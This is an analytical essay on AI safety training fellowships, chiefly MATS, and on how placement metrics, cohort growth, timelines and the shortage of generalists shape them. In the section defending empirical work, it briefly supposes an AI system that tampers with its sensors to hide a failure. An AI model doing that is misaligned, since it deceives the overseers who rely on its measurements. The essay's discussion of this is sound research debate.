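A program can be useful to the field even if all its fellows would have found jobs anyway. Hiring takes time from senior researchers, who are in short supply, and employers can learn something about a candidate from a place on a selective fellowship, much as they can from a degree from a prestigious university. One reader of the audit pointed out that a program that seems only to select fellows, without improving their prospects, may still benefit employers. The auditor agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers how much time and money they would have spent finding the same person themselves.

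Alumni seem to value this too. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that when MATS surveyed them again in 2025, 32 said the program had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé and 21 said it had led to a reference from their mentor. A mentor who has worked with someone for 12 weeks should know much more about them than an employer can learn from a few interviews.

Fellowships probably do help employers by screening candidates, but they are an expensive way to do it. MATS pays for each fellow's stipend and housing for 12 weeks, on top of its own staff. If screening were most of what a fellowship did, a paid work trial of a week or two could do much of it for less money. A program also saves employers less searching if it admits mainly people they would have recognised anyway than if it finds good people they would have overlooked.

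### Telling creaming from selection on merit

A program that wants a high placement rate will admit mostly the same people as one that wants the best researchers, so a list of fellows and their qualifications can't show which goal a program has. The two should differ in how they treat unusual applicants. An applicant who already has an offer from a safety team is almost certain to count as a placement, but the program can do little for them. Staff who care about their effect on the field would usually tell that person to take the job. An applicant with an original research idea that no organisation is hiring for might do valuable work and still lower the placement rate. Records of how staff decided such cases would show a program's goal better than averages would.

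A change in the incentive would provide even better evidence. Courty and colleagues could study this in job training because the rewards for enrolling each group changed for reasons unrelated to the applicants. A comparable test in AI safety would be possible if a funder announced that it would ignore placement rates, or if a program got guaranteed funding for several years. If the program then admitted more people from outside the field, concern about its placement rate had probably been keeping them out. If mentors kept choosing the same kinds of people, their preferences would be the better explanation, unless value capture had set in among the staff. Kairos's two-year grant might have been such a test, but Kairos changed its strategy at the same time.

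Programs can also check what each admission criterion predicts. A criterion that predicts who will find a job but not who will do good research would be a sign of creaming, especially if staff knew this and kept using the criterion. MATS has done part of this check on a commercial programming test. In winter 2023–24, 40% of admitted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Across three cohorts, scores predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

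This may be partly because most people who got in had high scores, so the scores varied little. The analysis still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. One would expect this from staff who care about research performance, since a program concerned only with placements would first check whether the test predicts who gets hired. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because mentors who like a fellow overall tend to rate them highly on everything.

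Comparing a program's fellows with its rejected applicants could show whether the fellows are closer to type A or type B, but not why the program chose them. Even a program that picked type A to raise its placement rate might have made the right choice.

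## Larger cohorts and faster throughput

A program can also improve its figures by taking more people, or by finishing with each of them sooner. Suppose it can pay for 600 hours of an experienced researcher's time. The researcher could spend six hours each on 100 beginners, or 120 hours each on five people. Say that ten of the beginners find jobs in the field within six months. Four of the five others do too, but two of them need more than a year. After six months, the program could report one of these sets of figures:

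| | 100 beginners | Five people with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 5 |
| Placements so far | 10 | 2 |
| Placement rate so far | 10% | 40% |

Funders who count participants or placements push programs toward large introductory courses, while funders who look at the placement rate push them to be small and selective. Both will undervalue mentoring if they check results before participants who need more time have found jobs.

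Some programs have grown fast. According to the podcast BlueDot Stories, MATS has grown from 15 participants to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again. MATS says its largest cohort, in summer 2026, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. There is less evidence that the training is getting shorter. MATS ran its autumn 2026 program for ten weeks instead of the usual 12, but its summer 2027 program is scheduled to last nearly 12. Many fellows also stay on for a funded extension of six months or more.

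Some evidence also counts against the idea that funders pay for headcount. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, grantmakers have at times deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations, and an influential 2022 memo warned that mass recruitment would dilute the field. Coefficient Giving's encouragement of Kairos suggests funders have become keener on growth since then. But Żurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many fellowships still admit fewer people than they have room for, and a program that mainly wanted a high headcount would fill those places.

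### Did MATS fellows get worse?

In November 2025, the growth of MATS led to an argument in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Ryan Kidd, the essay's author and co-executive director of MATS, wrote that the program had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts. He had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it so that it could run bigger cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He added that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but that they contributed less to the field.

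Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the 2025 application. It had also gone from accepting every mentor who applied to accepting 27%. Kidd said that placements, coding test scores and mentors' ratings of fellows had all risen consistently, but had no charts ready to show this.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence, as Kidd more or less conceded when another commenter objected. A program that takes 100 people will see its rate fall from 33% to 4.3% if applications rise from about 300 to about 2,300, even if none of the additional applicants are any good. The coding scores don't help much either, since MATS's own analysis found almost no correlation between them and mentors' later ratings. Placements can rise because employers have more money to hire.

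Habryka found the mentors' ratings the most interesting, but guessed that they had risen because more mentors now want little besides machine-learning skill. He asked whether MATS could break the ratings down by mentor. If the same mentors gave higher ratings each year, that would be fairly good evidence of improvement. Kidd didn't provide this breakdown. He agreed that mentors increasingly care about carrying out research well rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy, but considered this a good thing.

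Kidd and Habryka partly disagree about what makes a good fellow, and statistics can't settle that. But anyone could test Habryka's claim about half the fellows with a few written questions at the end of the program. Kidd said the claim didn't match his experience, though neither of them had test results.

A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fellow met fewer deeply impressive people in the later cohort, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some later fellows seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it.

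If that's accurate, admissions may have become better at keeping out weak candidates and worse at finding exceptional ones. The median fellow could then be about as good as before, or even better, while the program lost much of its value, because a few fellows may produce most of it. Another commenter suggested that attitudes changed because people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few cohorts, so later cohorts had to draw on newcomers.

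Habryka's explanation is that applicants have learned to game admissions, which has little to do with funders. If he is right, a falling acceptance rate would be a sign of more gaming. Rejected applicants who feel entitled to a place may also try to make the field's judgement worse to get in later. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards. Better admissions tests might solve the gaming problem, but funders could do little about it by asking for different statistics.

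Habryka also blamed employers. The organisations with the most money for hiring want machine-learning researchers, so a program that wants to place its fellows will train them for that work. A funder that rewards placements would add to this pressure, but employers would exert it anyway.

### Average quality and total value

Even if Habryka is right about the median, MATS may have been right to grow. Suppose a program has 30 fellows and adds 10 units of value to each fellow's work. It then admits 70 more fellows and adds 4 units to the work of each new fellow. The average falls from 10 to 5.8 and the median from 10 to 4, but the total rises from 300 to 580. Kidd likewise writes that he expects growth to do more good overall even if the average researcher gets worse.

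The calculation assumes that the first 30 fellows do as well as before, which might not be true if the program doesn't find more mentors. With the same amount of mentoring spread over 100 people, each fellow gets 30% as much. The result depends on how much mentoring matters:

| | Value per strong fellow | Value per additional fellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 fellows | 10 | none admitted | 300 |
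| 100 fellows, mentoring grows in step | 10 | 4 | 580 |
| 100 fellows, same mentoring, value rises with its square root | 5.5 | 2.2 | 318 |
| 100 fellows, same mentoring, value proportional to it | 3 | 1.2 | 174 |

All three of the larger programs would report the same headcount. In the square-root case, the program more than triples in size but its total value barely increases. If value is proportional to mentoring, total value falls by more than 40%. Even a higher total doesn't prove that growth was worth the money, because the funds for the 70 additional places might have been better spent elsewhere.

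MATS seems closest to having mentoring keep up with larger cohorts, since it had almost as many mentors as fellows in summer 2026, but that doesn't show how many hours of mentoring each fellow got. The mentors' own research could also suffer, because most of them had told MATS that an additional fellow would take time away from it.

Fast growth can also weaken a field's shared understanding. One commenter compared this to "Eternal September", a phrase from the early internet for a flow of newcomers too fast for a community to pass on its customs. Nobody knows what rate is too fast for a field. If a field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, one fifth of its people have less than a year's experience. Kidd writes about making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of about 33% to 78% a year. On the same assumption, 25% to 44% of people would be newcomers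 at any time.

Kidd's answer to worries about dilution is to keep standards high at later stages. The same commenter pointed out that this takes up skilled people's time and makes good candidates easier to overlook. It also does nothing for beginners in local groups, who need good peers to learn from before they apply to a program like MATS. In 2023, MATS called dilution a real and important concern, but two years later Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand it.

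Brief contact with many people also leaves staff knowing little about what those people will do next. Another commenter had helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The participant whose plans this person had most obviously changed soon left a job outside machine learning to make AI more capable at OpenAI. A program that counted career changes would have counted this as a success. Kidd estimates that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable at leading AI companies, which suggests that the problem is small in a program that spends months with each person. Nobody seems to have a similar estimate for short courses.

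### How many graduates the field can absorb

Graduates also need someone to work for. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their hiring needs. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with plenty of money mostly hire people who can work independently. They rely heavily on references from researchers they know, because a bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare.

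If a shortage of supervision limits hiring, training more juniors won't fill many more jobs. Employers who can take on 500 juniors a year will hire 500 whether programs produce 1,000 graduates or 2,000. The larger number gives employers a better choice, but it leaves 1,500 people without a job in the field instead of 500. A single program might not notice the limit. If it doubled its cohort, it could report nearly twice as many placements to funders, because its graduates would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other programs' alumni.

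At least 2,000 fellows will graduate in 2026. Some already have a job, and others will return to a degree or start another fellowship, so they won't all need a job at once. Still, it's hard to see how the field could supervise that many new researchers every year.

The interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they can tell when the code is badly designed. Juniors often accept whatever the tool produces, and someone has to rewrite it later. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work and more people who can judge which research is worth doing and direct AI systems to do it. This judgement is among the hardest things for a program to teach, so a fast course that mainly taught people to run experiments could be preparing them for jobs that organisations expect to have fewer of.

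Employers disagreed about how long programs should be. Some thought a three-month project was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A program could therefore speed up because employers asked it to, even if no funder cared about throughput.

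The study summarises impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and it contains little about policy jobs. But the shortage of supervisors is an awkward finding for a program that wants to grow tenfold, so MATS had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Kidd describes the same bottleneck more optimistically in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around January 2026. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that one person there had 18 people reporting to them. Kidd thinks employers have money and vacancies but can't find enough people good enough to justify the extra management. He sees this as a reason for programs to bring more people up to that standard, but it is a better argument for training future managers than for training more beginners. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for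 people who want to found organisations or build the field, which should help more with this shortage than another group of junior researchers would.

### What student groups learned

In autumn 2022, two student groups, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, received over 230 applications for an introductory course and enrolled about 130 people. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote about it. The organisers had planned to spend more time on research and machine-learning skills, but changed their minds when so many strong candidates applied. They later listed the focus on introductory teaching among their mistakes, because it left too little for experienced members to do.

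The organisers don't mention pressure from funders to enrol more people. An introductory course is much easier to expand than research supervision, and turning away promising applicants is unpleasant. Programs can therefore drift toward beginners for reasons unrelated to metrics, which makes it harder to blame metrics when larger programs do the same.

Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, describe a similar course at Georgia Tech in 2024–25. More than 90% of the group's organisers and active members had taken it, but fewer than 20% of the people who took it became active. The course was useful for finding members, but judging the group by enrolment would have overestimated the number of committed people at least fivefold.

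The following year, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative tried to teach more advanced skills with little direct contact. About 40 people joined study groups that used ARENA's bootcamp material, with mentoring on request. The initiative says only two of them still work with it, and it closed the study groups because it found that demanding material doesn't work with so little contact. Its organisers now advise other groups to invest heavily in a few exceptional people and to have many more individual conversations. They trace one member's path to a job as chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, back to an ordinary Tuesday dinner.

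The same organisers also recommend running more introductory courses if there are enough promising applicants. They had turned away several excellent people in the autumn for lack of space, and they don't trust their ability to pick the best in advance. A program can do this and still invest in a few people, because a large course can find them and individual mentoring can then develop them. It would be a mistake to expand the course so much that no time is left for mentoring.

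More than 15 members of the group got paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year, a result the organisers call exceptional. So concentrating on a few people needn't hurt a program's placement figures, at least if it counts placements over a whole year. But one good year at one university doesn't prove that the mentoring caused the placements. Almost everyone who succeeded had been interested in AI safety from early on, according to the organisers, so the organisers may have become better at spotting such people.

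### Whether short timelines justify speed

Many people in the field defend speed because advanced AI may arrive soon. They call their estimates of its arrival date "timelines". If only a few years are left, a researcher who needs five years of training will be ready too late. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone replying to a question about timelines said that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. If so, training programs could be worthwhile even on very short timelines.

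How short timelines must be to justify fast training depends on how much productivity researchers lose by it. Suppose the same money can train two people for three months or one person for two years, and the longer training makes a researcher three times as productive as the shorter one does. If T years remain, the short program produces 2 × (T − 0.25) years' worth of ordinary research, and the long one produces 3 × (T − 2). With two years left, the short program produces 3.5 years' worth and the long one produces none. They produce the same amount if 5.5 years remain, and with ten years left the long program produces 24 years' worth, compared with 19.5 for the short one.

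In the podcast interview, Kidd gave mid-2033 as his central estimate for human-level AI, with about a 20% chance by 2028, and said he gives extra weight to the earlier scenarios. At the end of 2026, mid-2033 is about six and a half years away, which would give 12.5 for the short program and 13.5 for the long one. Because the numbers are invented, that gap is too small to settle the question. Still, Kidd's central estimate alone doesn't justify choosing speed over depth, though the weight he puts on earlier dates could. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of longer training, which is that it prepares people to supervise others, and employers say they lack people who can.

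Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that outreach to students is worth much less in the 2027 scenario because there would be little time to train and employ anyone new. With more time, researchers can train others who then train more people. Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately should probably focus on short timelines, but that funders can probably do more good by preparing for somewhat longer ones. The paper is a rough research note whose estimates involve a lot of guesswork, but if it's right, funders of training have less reason to hurry than researchers who are already trained.

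Short timelines might even be a reason to cut introductory teaching. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to outmatch human experts around 2028. The commenter thought that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and therefore favored putting less effort into recruiting beginners now. Another commenter replied that newcomers don't need five years of experience to be useful, particularly with AI to help them, and that most of the field's impact comes from things other than research, such as helping people understand the risks. The first commenter agreed that the argument for recruiting fewer beginners was much weaker for policy and communications.

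Short timelines also don't mean that every project has to be quick. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research agenda can still be valuable because AI systems could later continue it. Without such an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. A fellow who spends three months clarifying a difficult problem might therefore contribute a lot without a publishable result. This depends on AI systems being capable enough to continue the work and trustworthy enough to be given it.

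Partly because of timelines, the Georgia Tech organisers decided to advertise less to undergraduates and do more for graduate students. Yixiong and Parv estimated that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become technically ready for a job, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed, arguing that student groups have most of their influence if AI takes more than five years, so they should keep giving beginners their first research experience. This can save a student about a year, but the path to an organisation that does good research still takes three years or more.

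The case for speed is therefore strongest for short programs that help experienced researchers and engineers move into AI safety. It is much weaker for large introductory courses, whose students may need years of further training. A funder who looked only at headcount would favour the introductory courses, because they can take far more people for the same money.

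## Recognised credentials and long-run research value

A program of any size has to decide which jobs to prepare people for and which research to encourage. Its placement rate doesn't help with either decision, because every alumnus in the field counts the same, whether they run an organisation, study a problem that hardly anyone else works on, or join a company team that already has thirty people.

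Critics say the programs produce too many researchers, and that too many of them do work that is easy to recognise but not very valuable. Most of these critics blame habit, status and legibility, and say little about what programs report to funders.

### A ladder for researchers

In August 2025, a critic of the field's training programs argued in an online essay that nearly all the ways into AI safety lead to research, although the field has a greater shortage of other people. The critic had completed a selective fellowship for school students, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully for others. The critic later found more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to become researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise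 and media work.

The essay's main concern is that the field selects people for one skill and then employs them for another. Many people who now run organisations or lobby governments first entered the field by being excellent researchers. Someone who is better than 94% of candidates at research would miss out on a fellowship, but might be better than 99% of them at advocacy. Such people may never try advocacy, because newcomers who see mostly research fellowships conclude that research is the way into the field. The fellowships get thousands of applications a year, while very few people write to organisations to offer other kinds of help.

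Topaz, a co-founder of Kairos, and three co-authors made a similar argument in April 2026, on behalf of Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety hub in Berkeley. They drew on two years of running training programs and on recent conversations with about 30 leaders of organisations. In their view, the field is now most short of generalists, such as program managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. Some of their figures are rough:

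| | Research | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | about 20 | about 7 |
| Fellows in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | about 300 |
| People already doing this work | a few thousand | a few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a typical vacancy | dozens | 0 to 5 |

"Research" here includes policy research. The seven other fellowships cover very different jobs, including journalism, founding companies, policy work in Washington and Brussels, and running student groups. Topaz and co-authors estimate that existing routes into field-building lead to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

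By these figures, roughly one fellow in nine trains for something other than research, close to the share of non-researchers already in the field. So the programs have more or less reproduced the field's existing mix, which is a problem only if the field now needs a different one. Topaz and co-authors think it does, because money and good ideas are no longer scarce and additional researchers outside the top tenth add less than they used to. They were also announcing a program to fix the shortage of non-researchers, so they had a reason to make it sound serious.

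Researchers can follow the usual route from BlueDot to MATS and then into a research job, adding recognised names to their résumés on the way. Generalists have no such route, and typically run a strong student group and hope that someone hires them. A few years ago, they could prove themselves by starting a project of their own, but that has become harder now that the field has established organisations and networks.

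### Why employers trust the ladder

The critic asks readers to imagine two applicants for a senior management job. One went through MATS, became a safety researcher and was later promoted to manage other researchers. The other has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The critic thought many employers would see the first as more committed to the mission, even if the second had put a lot of spare time into the cause, because MATS is a normal step in a research career anyway.

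A reader with a lot of hiring experience would also choose the former MATS fellow given only this information, but disagreed about the reason. The reader had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but thought a manager without a technical background couldn't learn enough to set good priorities. The reader also doubted that employers demand much proof of commitment, having hired at least four people who looked less committed than either imaginary applicant.

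A former civil servant who now does mathematics research agreed, and described once teaching maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation. All of them dropped out. These replies are fairly convincing about people who manage technical teams, but they don't show that anyone needs a research fellowship to organise conferences, deal with journalists or recruit staff.

The reader conceded that MATS also gives its fellows an advantage because employers know the program and what doing well in it looks like. The reader thought the team could easily have passed over two or three of the four people mentioned above if whoever read their résumés hadn't realised what made them stand out.

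This advantage can be large. Suppose applicants' ability has a variance of 1, and employers judge it with some error. For a familiar credential the error variance is 0.5, so an employer should give the evidence a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. For an unfamiliar record the error variance is 4, so the weight is only one fifth. If two applicants both look two units better than average, the employer's best estimates of their ability are 1.33 and 0.4 units above average. A reasonable, unprejudiced employer who interviews everyone with an estimate above 1 will therefore interview only the applicant with the familiar credential.

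A program that wants placements therefore has a reason to admit people whose records employers can already interpret, and to teach things that give fellows such records. But it would have much the same reason if it ignored its placement statistics and just wanted its fellows to get jobs.

People disagree about how much an outsider would need to learn. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, which draws on 2026 interviews, reports that several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks. The judgement and outside contacts that senior roles require take years to acquire. One of Topaz's co-authors gave a much less hopeful estimate in reply to readers. Newcomers tend to start with mistaken ideas about the field's priorities, and correcting these can take months and often fails. In a small organisation,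 a program manager makes strategic decisions nearly every week, so a bad hire does a lot of harm.

Both could be right, because large organisations have more jobs that require little strategic judgement. But the question matters a great deal to people like one commenter, who had spent more than 12 years building organisations and kept getting rejected for having no background in AI safety. Short paid trials would show employers how quickly such people learn, and would be more informative than further argument about résumés.

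Applicants adapt to what selectors can recognise. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* draws on about seven months of 2025 that its author spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. It concludes that repeated applications train people to signal competence when they could be acquiring it, and recommends finding people who already do useful work and offering them specific help. One supporter of this advice had handed an organisation to a volunteer who had proved reliable, and was very happy with the result. However, several readers pointed out that only people with savings or a flexible job can work for free. A paid fellowship gives others a chance to show what they can do.

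Earlier-stage groups can reinforce the emphasis on recognised credentials by counting admission to the next program as a success. Someone setting up an organisation to support effective altruism groups complained that too many community-building programs count how many participants go on to places like MATS or GovAI, which researches AI governance. This person thought such metrics were too prescriptive and discouraged participants from forming their own view of what matters.

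That complaint comes closest to blaming a metric, but programs choose that metric themselves, and no comparison of groups that do and don't use it backs the complaint. A student who has thought hard about the world might also decide that MATS is the best next step. The organiser prefers to judge a group by whether members raise objections that impress the organiser, with a rough check that at least some of them go on to ambitious work. Members could game that test too, by learning which objections the organiser likes.

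### Whether placement counts caused the shortage

If programs were mainly trying to maximise placements, they would probably train more generalists. Suppose a research vacancy has 24 qualified applicants, a generalist vacancy has three, and employers choose among them at random. A qualified person who applies for ten jobs has about a 35% chance of getting at least one offer if they are research jobs, and about a 98% chance if they are generalist jobs.

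In practice there are fewer generalist vacancies, and a program would have to bring its fellows up to a standard that very few of the hundreds of applicants reach. Even so, it's hard to blame a shortage of people in easily filled careers on programs caring too much about filling jobs. A headcount target doesn't explain the shortage either, since a course for program managers can take as many people as one for researchers.

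One better explanation comes from a reader of the critic's essay, who suggested that employers are reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff because weak operations work can do an organisation real damage, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Another is status, which Kidd blames in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Many of the people who made AI safety popular were academics or individual technology workers, and the field still gives researchers more prestige, pay and access to good offices than people who build organisations. Kidd builds organisations himself, so he would benefit if this changed.

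Kidd's experience suggests that programs can counteract this with little effort. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, and he says almost all he did to encourage them was to give a very short talk in each program and invite anyone interested to see him. He expects most of these founders already wanted to start something, so the talk may have had little effect.

There is also little sign that the main funder insisted on researchers. Topaz and co-authors refer readers to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving for a similar argument about the kinds of people the field lacks. Kairos turned toward generalists in February 2026, before it announced its $50 million grant. It would have been unlikely to take that risk if it believed its funder wanted only research placements.

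The first result of the change was the Generator Residency, which Kairos runs with Constellation. It brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months in summer 2026, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Residents plan and carry out projects with advice from experienced generalists and researchers. Two are running a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Others are building a talent directory for several organisations to share, or working as chiefs of staff. ML4Good also created a governance version of its bootcamp for people who don't want to do technical research, and someone involved gave the critic's argument as the reason.

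The residency has its own target of placing most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the program's end. So a program can measure placements and still train people for neglected roles. Residents who turn their projects into new organisations presumably don't count as job-seeking. Excluding them is reasonable, but it makes the figure hard to compare with a rate that covers all alumni.

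### The argument about easy problems

A different criticism, by Wentworth (2024) in *The Field of AI Alignment*, is that the field has drifted toward problems on which people can make visible progress and away from those that could decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth compared most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

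Wentworth illustrates this with two imaginary graduates who join MATS or a similar program. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the measurements people rely on could be wrong. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He produces small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and gets more funding. Wentworth thinks Bob's results do nothing for the problems that matter most.

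If this happens throughout a field, the effect can be large. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 20% of the first group and 70% of the second win another year of funding with their results. After two years, four people are still working on hard problems and 49 on easy ones. The share on hard problems has fallen from half to about 8%, even if nobody chose an easy problem to please a funder.

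Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He also describes newcomers who notice a hard problem, see no way to begin, and switch almost by reflex to something easier. They can justify this in many ways, such as by saying that their work will help with near-term AI systems, which will solve the harder problems later. He blames recruitment through university groups, which in his view attract fairly ordinary science students. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a physicist a few years past a PhD and let them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

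The metric in this story is visible research output. A placement rate could make matters worse, because Bob is easier to employ than Alice was before she changed direction. But Alice's move to governance would also count as a placement, so letting her try the hard problem first would not lower a program's placement rate, as long as she found her next job before placements were counted.

A funder can also favour recognisable research without using any statistics. The Vitalik fellowship, which pays for PhDs on existential risk from AI, requires applicants to have an academic adviser who will support their work and to provide a technical specification of their research. Fellows also send in a short progress report every year. One critic accepted that it was reasonable to require an adviser and a report, though both could cause problems, but rejected the specification outright, arguing that nobody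 can specify the most original work in advance. The critic guessed that only one or two of the dozen or so professors they knew at least slightly would happily supervise a student doing truly exploratory research.

In the same discussion, a grantmaker replied that even with much more money, it wouldn't be obvious that promising young researchers should get one to three years' pay without conditions. Many of them would lack mentors and any way to tell whether they were making progress. Wentworth's selection argument has the same problem. If funders ignored visible results, they would keep more people like Alice working on hard problems, including many who should have stopped.

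### The defence of empirical work

Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment research is misdirected, and links to other essays for the evidence, so his essay explains the pattern only to readers who already think it exists. One reviewer rated the essay negatively and wrote that much of what Wentworth criticises is simply a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows.

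A numerical example helps explain the disagreement about tractability. Suppose solving an easy problem is worth 1 unit and solving a hard one is worth 20. Someone with a 30% chance of solving the easy problem and a 1% chance of solving the hard one should choose the easy one, because their expected contribution is 0.3 units rather than 0.2. If their chance of solving the hard problem were 3%, they should choose that instead, because their expected contribution would be 0.6 units. So Bob may be right to work on debate even if Wentworth is also right that the field should look for people with better odds.

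Defenders of empirical work also think it addresses the main problem. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and alignment will probably go the same way. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought it more than 50% likely that existing methods, executed well, will be enough to align AI systems somewhat more capable than people, which could then help align stronger ones. The commenter thought this most likely if AI improves fairly slowly, because researchers would have more chances to catch early signs of trouble.

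The main question is whether experiments will reveal the failures that matter. In Wentworth's example, an AI system that tampers with its sensors can make a problem undetectable, so researchers can't learn from it by trial and error. If the worst failures are like that, good experimental results are a poor guide to safety, but the record of deep learning is encouraging if researchers can see those failures coming in weaker systems.

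Even people who share some of Wentworth's concerns don't accept his verdict on the field. He praised the ILIAD conference as a gathering of people who work on the core problems, but one of its co-organisers called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. The co-organiser was excited about some interpretability research and thought alarming demonstrations probably influence policy far more than deep theory does. Another researcher thought organisations such as Redwood Research and METR do work that makes sense for the big problem, but was less sure about academia and MATS.

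A program can't resolve this disagreement by reporting better numbers. If it moves from theory to experiments, its placement rate may well rise, and people will see the change as progress or distortion depending on which side they take.

### What MATS rewards

A critic accused MATS of removing its mentors who worked on hard problems and keeping those who worked on easy but useless ones. Five hours later, the critic partly withdrew the charge, adding that the comment was getting more approval than it deserved because it was political and aggressive, took very little effort and contained no argument.

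Kidd replied that both mentors had received a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research program, and that MATS had offered to help them hire people, including through its alumni database. The critic was not fully satisfied, and thought that an organisation that defers to a committee of experts is still responsible for choosing good research. Kidd acknowledged that the choice of committee members introduces some bias and asked for nominations.

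Some other evidence is consistent with the original accusation. In a separate discussion, a commenter judged that only two of the five mentors in a recent MATS track on "agency" were trying to work out what agency is in principle. An earlier, smaller program had six mentors in roughly that area. This is one person's classification, but it fits Kidd's own description of a shift from theoretical to empirical research.

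However, MATS has considered more than demand. In one earlier program, a third to a half of the projects were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and MATS later reduced that share. Kidd says the program picks some mentors to keep its research varied and includes people with divergent views on the committee. He also expects mentors to care more about high-level strategy again as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

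Fellows may be under more pressure than the program to do recognisable work. One MATS mentor wrote that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, legible projects do more for the fellows' careers. Most projects at a recent poster session had seemed shallow to this mentor, who accepted that three months is very short for deep work. As an intern in 2017, the mentor had spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. The internship led to a few blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer, but the mentor believed it had encouraged deeper thinking later.

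For the latest cohort, this mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking without feeling they had to produce anything. MATS evidently allowed this, which suggests that any pressure it feels to place people doesn't affect every project. But such mentors seem rare. Someone with no PhD or coding skills wrote that it had been incredibly difficult to find a mentor who would let a fellow just think and write until a thesis emerged.

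Selection also contributes to this. *MATS Models*, an earlier account of the roles in an alignment research team, describes experimentalists as the easiest to recruit, because machine-learning experience on a résumé is a decent guide to ability and ordinary degrees and jobs teach most of the skills. A program that took the applicants it could judge most confidently would end up with many experimentalists, whatever it reported to its funders.

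MATS's evaluations mix recognisable achievements with less visible ones. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported mentors' opinions on whether 56 fellows could reach three milestones that employers and funders can easily recognise. The mentors thought 77% could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation.

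But MATS also asked fellows how much they had improved in less visible ways, so it probably cares about more than placements. On average, fellows rated their gain in breadth of knowledge at 1.93 points out of ten, in depth of technical skill at 1.53, in research taste at 1.35 and in their ability to explain how their work would reduce risk at 1.25. The smaller gains were in the abilities that Wentworth and the critics of MATS care about most. The differences are modest, and people are poor judges of their own taste, so this is weak evidence that MATS neglects those abilities.

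### Which employers the alumni join

The commenter who said that AI safety nonprofits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and Bay Area prestige thought these three sources reinforce one another. Companies largely determine prestige, because most of the strongest safety researchers already work for them. Anyone who wants to grow a lot needs money from Coefficient Giving, whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's. Ambitious founders will therefore tend to do whatever the companies want or approve of. The commenter added that a sceptic could describe MATS this way, and ask why scarce charitable money should pay to train recruits for extremely rich companies.

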